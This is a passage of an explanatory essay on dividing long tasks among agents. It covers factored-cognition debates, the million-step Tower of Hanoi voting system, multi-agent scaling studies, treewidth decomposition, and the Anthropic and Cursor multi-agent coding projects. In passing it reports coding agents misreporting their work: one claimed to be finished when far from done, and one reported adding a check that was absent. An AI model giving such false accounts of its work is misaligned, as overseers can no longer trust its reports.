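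It also depends on whether workers can check an answer other than by reading the argument for it. In the microtask studies, a function that looked right could still fail its tests, and reviewers in Aghayi and LaToza's crowds rejected about 40% of the contributions they examined. When a commenter suggested giving the people in a tree a laboratory, Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if they could run experiments. Many questions that alignment researchers care about, such as whether a plan is wise, have no quick test.

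### Copies with the same interests

Wei Dai also doubted that such trees would work, but he thought Wentworth was too confident in arguing from human organisations. Much of what goes wrong in organisations comes from conflicting interests, which copies of one agent wouldn't have. Dai pointed out that the standard economic theories of why firms exist, and why monopolies are harmful, assume that the participants want different things. Most of the inefficiencies in these theories disappear if the participants all want the same thing.

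Wentworth had studied the same theories and drawn a different lesson. He thought the main obstacle was credit assignment, or working out which contributions caused a good or bad result. Economists usually treat this as a question of incentives, because people claim credit they don't deserve. He argued that it is at least as much a question of information. Even if everyone in a factory shares one goal, they need to know which materials are scarce and which uses matter most, and prices are an efficient way to convey this.

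Another participant in the discussion gave an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The residents spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do, until they agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They already trusted each other to report honestly, but the charge still saved a lot of negotiation because people could see what their outings cost everyone else.

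Dai accepted that prices carry information, but pointed out that working out such costs is mainly laborious, and a tree has, in theory, unlimited free labour. He also asked how Wentworth could know from human organisations that credit assignment would remain hard without conflicting interests, since real organisations nearly always have both problems. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who basically wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that people hide evidence against their own answers almost by reflex, and that a model trained to imitate people would do so too.

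The relay offers some evidence that neither Wentworth nor Dai used. The 41 players on Pandigital Step Numbers had no departments to protect and presumably all wanted the right answer, yet they couldn't work out which line was making the program fail. This supports Wentworth's view that credit assignment is hard even without a conflict of interest. CrowdCode's method of turning a correction into a test supports Dai, because it lets workers trace a mistake through a program just by doing more work, but it works only when somebody can say what a function should have returned.

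### How much a small trial can show

Shah, who had predicted the relay's difficulties, remained more hopeful than Wentworth about large automated trees. One of his reasons was that training a thousand employees to work together in a particular way takes a thousand times as much effort as training one, whereas a tree made of copies of one model needs to learn the method only once. An automated tree could therefore use far more elaborate methods than the volunteers, who had to invent theirs during the game. Wentworth found this convincing, but said that if so much depended on it, people should already be testing such methods on humans.

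Shah's other reason was that Ought's relay had only 288 turns, while repeated distillation could approximate a tree of about 10^30 agents. Another commenter on Ought's work didn't expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises without extra tricks, and doubted that Ought had expected it either.

Wentworth replied that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any failed idea by saying it might work at a vastly larger scale. Shah agreed that size would help only if a larger group of short-lived workers does at least slightly better than a smaller one. He was fairly confident that small teams of people beat individuals, but he had raised the question of size mostly as a reason not to rely too much on intuitions about such large organisations.

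The reply is right that the relay result doesn't refute the thesis, since 288 turns by beginners can't rule out what 10^30 trained agents might do. By the same reasoning, a better score would have been weak evidence for the thesis. Shah's condition is easier to test, because it requires only groups of different sizes whose members all get the same short time to work. Neither Ought nor the microtask researchers made that comparison. Aghayi and LaToza came closest, but they compared a crowd with developers who each had more than three hours to learn the whole program.

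## AI agents that each take one small step

Ought's relay had 288 turns. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of AI agents that took more than a million turns at a puzzle without a mistake, with each agent making only one move. Very short subtasks worked far better here than in the relay, but the puzzle was also much easier to divide.

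### Twenty discs

The puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. Discs of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move them all to the third peg. The player moves one disc at a time, from the top of one peg to another, and can never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

To move n discs, a player first moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then the largest, then the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^n − 1 moves. Cognizant (2025), whose AI lab ran the experiment, counts 1,048,575 moves for 20 discs, and every one had to be correct.

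Meyerson and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the leading models of mid-2025 reliably wrote out the whole solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with five or six discs, which take 31 and 63 moves. With more discs, the models' success rate fell to zero. A short computer program can solve the puzzle with any number of discs, but Meyerson and colleagues wanted to know how long a chain of language-model steps could run without an error.

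The agents follow a simple rule. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disc, the agent moves that disc one peg along, or from the third peg back to the first. Otherwise, the agent makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc in place. With two discs, the small one goes to the second peg, the large one goes to the third, and then the small one goes on top of the large one.

Each agent receives the rules, this procedure, the last move and the current position of every disc. It replies with a move and the new positions, which the system passes to the next agent. The instructions mention the goal of the puzzle, but an agent doesn't need it or any record of the earlier moves, so its subtask is self-contained. The relay players' notes grew with every turn, but the message between these agents always consists of one move and three lists containing 20 numbers in total.

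### A lead of three votes

Several agents answer each step separately. The system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then adopts it.

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that there is only one wrong alternative. If k is 2, the votes might go right, wrong, right, right, which has probability p³(1 − p). The mirror image, in which the wrong answer wins by the same route, has probability p(1 − p)³. The right answer's victory is more likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))². Since the winner always finishes exactly k votes ahead, the same reasoning applies to every possible sequence of votes, and the chance of adopting the wrong answer is:

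1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

When errors are rare, this is close to ((1 − p)/p)^k. If each vote is right 99% of the time, the 20-disc puzzle comes out as follows:

| Required lead, k | Chance that a step is wrong | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

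Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes about one extra vote per step. This adds a third to the work and makes a task that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. Each vote added to the lead reduces the error rate by a factor of 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger.

Meyerson and colleagues also calculate the cost of having each agent make several moves. Two long answers are much less likely to match in every detail, so the system has to collect many more of them. By their formula, with 99% accuracy and a target of a 95% chance of success, assigning each agent 1,000 moves costs about 17,000 times as much as assigning one, while assigning ten costs only about 9% more. This is a strong reason to avoid very large subtasks, but little reason to insist on the smallest possible ones.

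The system also discards answers that seem confused, which it identifies by length and format. It rejects any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) or in the wrong format, including a list of positions that doesn't contain each disc exactly once. In one long answer, the model missed that the smallest disc was on top of another and found three supposedly legal moves when there should have been only one under the rule. It then went back and forth until it ran out of space. About 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones.

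Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of steps. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, made the fewest errors of the proprietary models. They estimate that using the smaller gpt-4.1-mini saved them thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. By their formula, a three-vote lead gives a 95% chance of success if fewer than about one vote in 275 is wrong, and gpt-4.1-mini's error rate was low enough to meet that requirement.

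The full run solved the puzzle without an error. It needed at least three votes per step, for a total of more than three million. We can't reliably estimate the system's success rate from one run, but this run is strong evidence that wrong steps are very rare on this puzzle.

### Mistakes that agents share

Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The only legal move was to put disc 2 on top of disc 13. Some agents instead moved disc 13 onto the third peg, because they mistook disc 14, at the bottom of that peg, for the top disc. They disagreed about where disc 13 ended up, which split the wrong votes between two answers. A few lines of code could have rejected both answers as illegal, but the system had no such check.

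If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong at no more than one or two steps in the whole run. They were both wrong at many more steps when the system accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding these answers reduced the number of such steps, and Meyerson and colleagues think this may have been critical to the result.

*Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a specification for modelling teams of people and AI agents, represents shared mistakes in a simple way. It assumes that on some fraction of tasks, a single random draw determines whether all the agents are right or all are wrong. On the remaining tasks, their errors are independent.

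Suppose this happens at one step in 10,000 of the 20-disc puzzle, and that the single draw is wrong 1% of the time. On average, the agents will agree on about one wrong move in the whole puzzle. The chance of finishing without an error can't exceed 35%, however large a lead the system requires. Agreement between agents is therefore a less reliable signal than the click Simon's burglar hears, which occurs only when a dial is right.

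Some steps may also be so difficult that most votes are wrong, and voting then makes errors more likely. If only 40% of votes are right and the rest agree on the same wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces that to less than 2%.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of pieces on a line have to swap places by sliding and jumping. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the correct strategy and compared three methods, with 50 attempts each: a single agent handling each step, agents voting on each step until one answer led by three votes, and their own method, LEAD.

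| Pieces on each side | Moves needed | One agent per step | One-step agents with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The model was nearly always right on most steps, but on a few steps it was wrong more than half the time when there were 12 or more pieces a side. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, it was wrong at most 8% of the time on any step. A single unrecoverable step ruins a solution, so a puzzle with fewer than 200 moves can be harder for one-step agents than one with a million.

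LEAD first has agents vote on a single step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, agents predict the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the system counts the predictions for the disputed move. Looking ahead helps because a wrong move can lead to a position that makes no sense. This restores some of the context that agents lose when a task is divided into very small steps, but a mistake that every agent makes in the initial vote still goes undetected.

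Pushkin and Abbé don't refute the million-step result. They agree that isolating steps generally helps, and they didn't test the rule for discarding suspect answers. That rule might have caught some of the errors, though they doubt it would catch a mistake the model makes confidently. They also found that different models struggled with largely different steps, so a mixture of models might share fewer mistakes.

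*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the million-step run as an example of its theory that dividing long tasks and cross-checking the work makes them reliable. But the theory concerns checks with definite outcomes, whereas the run relied on repeated random sampling. The paper acknowledges that the two match only in structure, so it adds little independent support.

### What people supplied

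Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a strategy) from execution (following it). They tested only execution. People decided that one move was one step, wrote the strategy into every agent's instructions, and chose what each agent would pass to the next.

That help may not have mattered much for this puzzle, because language models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one. But the Tower of Hanoi is famous, and its solution appears in many textbooks. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no such division, or have one that nobody can find.

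In a smaller experiment, agents decided how to split up the task themselves. Some proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the results, and others voted on the proposals. The process then repeated on the simpler problems. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of those with six digits. Although the agents chose how to split the problem, multiplication is another task for which textbooks already explain how to do this.

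The 2018 amplification experiments had the same gap, since a hand-written algorithm divided the problems. Christiano and colleagues note that carrying out those divisions in full would have been inefficient for every puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, however, the division takes little enough computation to run at every step.

Meyerson and colleagues also hope that agents with such narrow jobs will be easier to audit and less able to collude. Their experiment doesn't test this, since agents moving discs have no reason to collude.

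### When extra agents help

The Tower of Hanoi can't show which other tasks are worth dividing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They organised the teams in four ways:

- independent agents work in parallel, and the system joins their answers without checking them
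- in a centralised team, a coordinating agent divides the task and checks the results
- in a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other
- a hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion

A single agent and a team had the same total reasoning budget. The changes below are relative to the single agent, so a gain of 80.8% in financial analysis means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

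| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best change reported | Worst change reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
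| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. In one Minecraft task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, put the stone in place and crafted it. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the team's messages used up budget it needed for reasoning.

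Kim and colleagues attribute the teams' losses in Minecraft to its sequential steps. Another possible explanation is that a single agent already succeeded often, which left less room for improvement. But a single agent did even better on office work, where most teams lost little or gained slightly, so the kind of task probably matters too.

They also report that adding agents tends to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, and they call this their most robust finding. The evidence is weaker than that, because the term for this effect in their statistical model was no longer reliable after they allowed for having only six sets of tasks. The result that held up best was that systems generally do better on tasks where a single agent does better, which is much less surprising. If the 45% pattern is real, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks as models get stronger.

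Their error amplification figures, 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams, estimate the extra computation that results from coordination failures rather than the increase in failed tasks. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

There is also no obvious best size for a team. Kim and colleagues argue that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once there are more than three or four. Yet in their test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, performance peaked at seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Total use kept rising with the number of agents, and lower use per agent doesn't necessarily mean better software.

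The losses in Minecraft are compatible with the million-step result, even though every move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the one before, because the two experiments divided the work differently. The agents solving the puzzle took turns, and each received everything it needed from the one before, while the Minecraft teams split a short job into roles and then had to coordinate them. Meyerson and colleagues could also use as many votes as they needed, whereas a Minecraft team had to do better than a single agent on the same budget.

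### Measuring coupling with treewidth

It would be useful to know how well a task divides before trying to divide it. Kim and colleagues gave each set of tasks a complexity score between 0 and 1, but financial analysis (0.41) and Minecraft planning (0.42) scored almost the same and had results at opposite extremes. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses treewidth, a measure from graph theory that reflects how tightly the parts of a problem are coupled.

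To find it, one draws a constraint graph, with a dot for each thing to be decided and a line between any two that appear in the same constraint. Their example is about scheduling meetings. In a slightly larger version, Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately, Charlie has to meet Dana, and Dana has to meet Erin. Nobody can be in two meetings at once, so a line connects any two meetings that share a person:

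AB — AC — CD — DE

The next step is to cover the graph with overlapping groups, called bags, and link the bags into a tree. Each constraint must fit inside at least one bag, and the bags that contain a given meeting must form a connected part of the tree. Three bags are enough for this graph: {AB, AC}, {AC, CD} and {CD, DE}. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest bag, in the covering that keeps that bag as small as possible. For this graph, the treewidth is 1.

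If Erin also has to meet Bob, the new meeting conflicts with AB and DE, and the chain becomes a ring. Bags of two no longer work, but {AB, AC, CD}, {AB, CD, DE} and {AB, DE, EB} do, so the treewidth is 2. If all five meetings need the same room, each conflicts with every other, so they all have to go in one bag. The treewidth is then 4, and the problem can't be usefully divided.

A bag corresponds to a part of the task, and the meetings it shares with neighbouring bags are the interface. If each meeting has ten possible times, an agent responsible for two meetings has 100 combinations to consider, an agent responsible for three has 1,000, and an agent responsible for five has 100,000.

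Each agent also has to report all the times that would work, or change its answer later if necessary. If Bob is free only in the afternoon, an agent that sees only AC and CD might schedule Alice and Charlie for the afternoon, leaving no time for Alice and Bob.

The Tower of Hanoi also has a treewidth of 1 if one treats the positions of all the discs and the last move as a single item, because each item is then linked only to the next. Agents can't work on the steps in parallel, but each agent has to pass very little to the next. Treewidth measures how much the parts have to share, not whether agents can work on them at the same time.

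Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on logic puzzles told as stories. An agent normally saw the full list of conditions. With their method, it saw only the conditions in the bag that contained the one it was violating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate rose from 49.3% to 58.1%, and Llama-3-70B's, an open model from Meta, rose from 21.5% to 36.5%. On a test of turning questions into database queries, dividing up the database in a similar way gave 56.09% accuracy, compared with 50.68% for a method in which the model explores several lines of reasoning.

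In the logic puzzles, however, the agent still received the whole story at every turn. The gain therefore shows that focusing an agent on a few related conditions helps, but not that agents can do without the rest of the problem. Zhou and colleagues also point out that ordinary software can solve both kinds of task directly.

The puzzles came with every condition in logical form, so software could draw the graph and choose the bags. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that many practical problems can't be represented so completely. Engineers working on the aircraft engine that Sosa and colleagues studied discovered some interfaces only as they worked. A graph drawn at the start of the project would have lacked those interfaces and could have made the engine look easier to divide than it was.

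## Large programs written by many AI coding agents

In early 2026 Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, each described dividing the work of writing a large program among many coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files, run commands and see the results. Both accounts come from the people who ran the projects, and neither project was a controlled experiment. But both companies published the code, so outsiders could examine it.

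### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes assigning sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the C programming language from scratch in Rust. The compiler had to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini specified a few features of the design and left the rest to the agents.

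The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. That is about fifty lines and ten dollars per session. They read about fourteen tokens for every one they wrote, partly because they started each session with no memory of earlier ones and had to work out how the program was organized.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, such as handling `if` statements, it added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software accepted only the first claim, and the other agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and removed its claim, and a new session began. The agents had no manager and couldn't send each other messages. Most of them picked whatever problem seemed most obvious to work on next.

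A session resembles a turn in Ought's relay, since the newcomer depends on the code and notes that others have left. Carlini told the agents to keep those notes up to date. But a session could last much longer than the relay's ten minutes. If the agents worked around the clock, the average was a little under three hours. An agent could also read any part of the program, and its task might not be self-contained.

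Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because agents working unsupervised will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it is the wrong one. At first the tests also made the work easy to divide, because there were many failing tests and each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different existing program, such as the database SQLite, and worked on getting it to compile.

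He also divided the testing among the agents. Left alone, they would spend hours running tests, so he gave them the option of running a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could see when it had broken something. Different agents got different samples, so together they covered all the tests.

### When every agent found the same bug

This arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because that was one huge problem instead of hundreds of separate ones like those in a test suite. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

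Compiling the kernel was like opening Simon's safe when the dials don't click, because an agent could learn that the whole build had failed but not which files its compiler had got wrong. To help agents locate the errors, Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler that he could assume was correct. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it didn't, an agent could move some of those files to GCC and try again.

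A rough calculation shows why this made the task divisible. Suppose the agents' compiler gets twenty of the kernel's files wrong. When it compiles all the files, every build contains all twenty mistakes, and every agent starts with the same one. When it compiles a random 5%, the chance that a build contains exactly one of the faulty files is:

20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19 ≈ 38%

More than a third of the builds contain a single faulty file, and another 36% contain none. Different agents will usually be looking for different faulty files.

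Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and a random 5% sample of files would include both files in a given pair only once in 400 builds on average. To find these pairs, Carlini had to use delta debugging, which shrinks a failing combination step by step. The vibration between the engine's vanes and blades was a similar problem, because neither team could have found it by studying its own part.

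A person came up with this repair. The agents kept fixing the same bug until he saw that the work could no longer be divided among them and wrote a new test. The test was possible because Linux was already split into files, and because GCC and the new compiler follow the same conventions, so files compiled by either could go into one kernel. Somebody writing a new kind of program has no finished version to swap parts with.

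The finished compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processor, and it also compiles several other large programs and the game Doom. However, its output runs more slowly than GCC's even when all of GCC's optimisations are switched off, and it doesn't yet have a reliable assembler or linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. It also relies on GCC to compile a small piece of code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, because that code must fit in 32 kilobytes and the agents' compiler produced a version of more than 60.

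Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting such changes, but he still couldn't get the agents to fix several of the compiler's limitations, and he thinks the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. A team's progress therefore depends heavily on what one agent can do, as well as on how the work is divided.

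### Cursor's browser

Cursor tried several ways of dividing the work of building a browser engine before one worked. Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, first asked a single agent to plan the engine, then repeatedly told it to keep going. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin recalls that the agent wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of what it was doing and often claimed to have finished when it was far from done.

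Lin then let agents of equal rank organise themselves through a shared file, where each one checked what the others were doing and claimed a task. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. He reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock for too long or never released it, and that twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three.

The size of that loss isn't surprising. If each task took an hour and its agent held the lock for twenty minutes, at most three tasks could finish per hour, however many agents there were. Carlini's agents also used locks, but each lock covered one task, while Cursor's agents all needed the same lock.

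Without the lock, the agents chose small, safe changes, and none took on anything hard or built a whole feature. Carlini's agents also chose their own work but apparently did not have this problem, perhaps because a long list of failing tests gave them something definite to fix.

Lin's next scheme had one agent plan everything in advance and another supervise the workers. The scheme moved at the speed of the slowest worker and couldn't adapt when the work turned up new problems. Conway had the same complaint about dividing the work first, though here changing the plan took only some computing time. Lin then merged the planner and the supervisor into a single agent, which had so many duties that it sometimes stopped assigning work or did the coding itself.

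The version that lasted closely resembles Ought's question tree. A planner at the top is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. When part of the project seems separable, the planner hands it to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker at the bottom receives one task, has no information about the larger system, and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends one report to the planner that assigned the task.

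Unlike the workers in Ought's scheme, each worker here has a copy of the entire program, so it can look up things that nobody thought to tell it. Planners also aren't limited to fifteen minutes, so they can keep receiving reports from workers and revise their plans in response. The reports include the result and any concerns, surprises and departures from the instructions. This partly solves a problem with Ought's scheme, in which an isolated worker might make a decision that affects another branch and never mention it.

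In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. Each machine ran around 300 of them on its own part of the browser. In a demonstration, the machine assigned to CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, had nine planners and 111 tasks in progress. Most changes didn't conflict, Lin said, because the planners tried to minimize overlap between tasks.

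The longest run took about a week and produced over a million lines of code. Lin says the agents used trillions of tokens but doesn't say how much they cost. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). When Lin showed it to Willison, it loaded usable versions of Wikipedia and CNN, though a little slowly. The pages ran without JavaScript, the language that makes them interactive, because the agents had switched it off while they were still building support for it.

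### Errors that come and go

Cursor at first used an integrator, an agent that checked and combined the workers' changes. With hundreds of workers, it became a bottleneck, and Lin removed it. He also stopped requiring every change to be correct. Under that rule, a single typo could stop the whole system as many agents left their tasks to try to fix it and got in each other's way. Once he allowed small errors, an agent usually fixed each one soon afterwards, and the error rate stayed low and steady.

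A program with a steady error rate can still contain errors most of the time. The system made about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak. If one change in a hundred introduced an error, and each error lasted six minutes on average, ten errors would arise each hour and an average of one would be present at any moment. If the errors arose independently, the program would be free of them only about 37% of the time. Lin suggests taking regular snapshots and having an agent clean one up before each release.

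This tolerance depends on errors being easy to detect. The Rust compiler rejects a program that calls a function in the wrong way, so another agent soon finds the mistake. The agents could also consult the official web standards, and they compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. But a poor choice of architecture produces no error message. Cursor's agents made at least one such choice, in their first simple browser, which couldn't be extended into a full one.

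Lin blames his instructions for this. He says agents follow bad instructions as faithfully as good ones, and that he had to spell out things he thought were obvious, including that the browser should run at a reasonable speed. He had also asked for a browser built from scratch without saying which existing code the agents couldn't use. One agent needed JavaScript before the others had finished writing their own JavaScript engine, so it brought in an existing one, apparently leaving a message that someone should replace it later.

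In a later run, the agents rebuilt the program from one large block into many self-contained crates, the units that Rust compiles separately. The code was badly broken for a few days, but afterwards the agents spent far less time waiting for it to compile and got several times as much done. So the program's structure affected how many agents could usefully work on it, which fits Torvalds's suggestion that open-source projects need modular code to succeed.

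In another project, agents took more than three weeks to move Cursor's own code from Solid to React (two toolkits for building user interfaces), adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed Cursor's automatic checks but still needed careful review. In a migration like this, the existing program shows what the parts are and what each must do, so agents can use it as both a plan and a reference.

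### One agent, one person, three days

A programmer who was annoyed by the publicity around Cursor's browser built another with a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that it took three days and 20,000 lines of Rust, compared with about 1.6 million lines for Cursor's. Willison opened his own website in it, and everything was in the right place, but one picture was missing. He had assumed a project like this would need many agents and millions of lines.

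Cursor's agents were attempting a full browser, including JavaScript, while the smaller program draws pages and does little else. Lin says he built the browser mainly to test his system of agents. It had eighty times as much code as the smaller program, but what a visitor could see was not proportionately greater. A talented engineer also directed the smaller project's agent throughout, whereas Cursor's agents ran for a week without anyone steering them. The engineer may have supplied much of what Cursor's planners lacked.

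### Two agents with overlapping features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with many on the same tasks under equal conditions, which neither Carlini nor Lin did with their larger projects. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues wrote groups of plausible new features for 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. They wrote tests for each feature and confirmed that all the features in a group could work together by adding them to one program.

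In each of the 652 tasks, two agents must add one feature each. An agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but it can message its partner at any time. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the comparison condition, one agent must add both features.

Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, around half as often as a single agent. Across all five models tested, pairs did 30% worse on average. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents can spare more effort for coordination on easy tasks, but can't coordinate effectively as tasks get harder. The gap can't be large on the hardest tasks, which are defined as the ones single agents fail most often.

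They also tested larger groups on 46 tasks, where two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time and four agents only 30%. Some of this decline may have nothing to do with coordination. If each extra agent brings an extra feature, as the design for pairs suggests, more features have to pass. A success rate of 68.6% for two features implies about 83% for each, if they pass or fail independently. The last column below shows the success rates this implies for three and four features, assuming no additional trouble between agents.

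| Agents | Success rate | Expected from the extra features alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 46.5% | 57% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 47% |

On these assumptions, somewhat less than half of the fall from two agents to four needs another explanation, such as poor coordination. The tasks came from only three groups of features, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps sending messages. The messages made the two sets of changes less likely to conflict, especially when an agent sent a plan at the very start: conflicts occurred in 29.4% of those cases, compared with 51.5% of the others. But pairs that could send messages were no more successful overall than pairs that couldn't.

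Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where to edit from what to build. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would change but never discussed the values that both pieces of code would use, so they had no agreed interface. Their changes merged cleanly, but the program failed.

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures and attributed 42% to agents that ignored what they had been told about their partner's work, and another 32% to agents that broke promises. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program didn't contain the check. Its partner couldn't verify the report because it couldn't see the other agent's copy of the code.

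The pairs of agents did about as well without messages as with them. This is somewhat encouraging for Ought's approach, since it suggests that an isolated worker may not lose much by being unable to talk to the others. But with or without messages, the pairs did worse than one agent that could see both features.

### Why the swarm could do what the pair could not

The choice of tasks partly explains why hundreds of agents could write a browser when two often couldn't add two features to a library. Cursor's planners tried to keep tasks separate, whereas Khatua and colleagues chose features that affect the same code. In 77.3% of their tasks, even the correct solutions written by people conflicted. A good planner would probably have given both features to the same worker, or made one wait for the other.

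Both projects also let agents fix mistakes after combining their work. In *CooperBench*, neither agent sees the merged program, so each has to anticipate every problem. Carlini's agents merged other agents' changes into their own copy before submitting anything, and he says they often found and resolved conflicts. Cursor's agents could break the program temporarily because others would repair it. Most engineering teams can also combine the parts and try again, so *CooperBench* measures a narrower skill than teamwork. But it measures that skill under controlled conditions, and neither company ran a controlled experiment.

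The studies also set different standards. A pair fails if any test for either feature fails, while a browser that draws most of a page counts as a partial success. Kim and colleagues also found that none of their teams beat a single agent at fixing software.

Carlini used Opus 4.6 and Lin mostly used GPT-5.2. Both are newer than any model in *CooperBench*, so its 25% figure is weak evidence of what agents can do now. In July, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compared Cursor's old swarm with a newer one by having each build SQLite from scratch. Lin reports that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. That is progress over Cursor's earlier system, but it doesn't alone show that a swarm does better than one agent.

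### Whether agents can design

Flint wrote in 2020 that people had automated search but not design. Coding agents are a product of search, yet they write and document functions with clear names and stated inputs. The compiler and the browser are a way to test how much of Flint's loop of construction and factorisation the agents can perform.

The agents can certainly do construction, but the evidence on factorisation is more mixed. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, a widely used set of parts for building compilers, went through the history of the agents' compiler. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he reports that the first major change laid out the basic architecture all at once, with the division into parts that university courses teach. The documents describing each part impressed him, and he compares the whole to something a strong team of undergraduates might build.

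The agents didn't have to find a good way to divide the work, because compiler engineers had developed one over decades and the model had learned it from their code. Similarly, language models already know the usual strategy for the Tower of Hanoi. Lattner saw nothing new in the design. He thinks AI has automated implementation and made design more important. This is one expert's opinion, and he runs an AI software company.

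Cursor's browser partly contradicts the idea that agents can reuse a familiar division. Browsers are also well documented, and the agents had the official standards, yet their first architecture was a dead end. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Gregory Terzian, a maintainer of the browser engine Servo, calling the code "a tangle of spaghetti". He thought it could never support a real web engine, though he favoured using AI to build one with far more human involvement. Lin says new agents could still understand the code and make progress. Both could be right, because an agent can often add a feature to a program whose structure will cause trouble later.

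Agents can also reorganise code they have already written. Cursor's agents split a single block into many crates, which made their later work faster. Carlini found that code written by language models often repeats existing functions, so he assigned one agent to merge duplicates and another to criticise the design and make structural changes. He made factorising a separate job, whereas a programmer like Flint does it as part of the same work, because the code has become hard to follow. Without an agent assigned to merge them, the duplicates might well have piled up.

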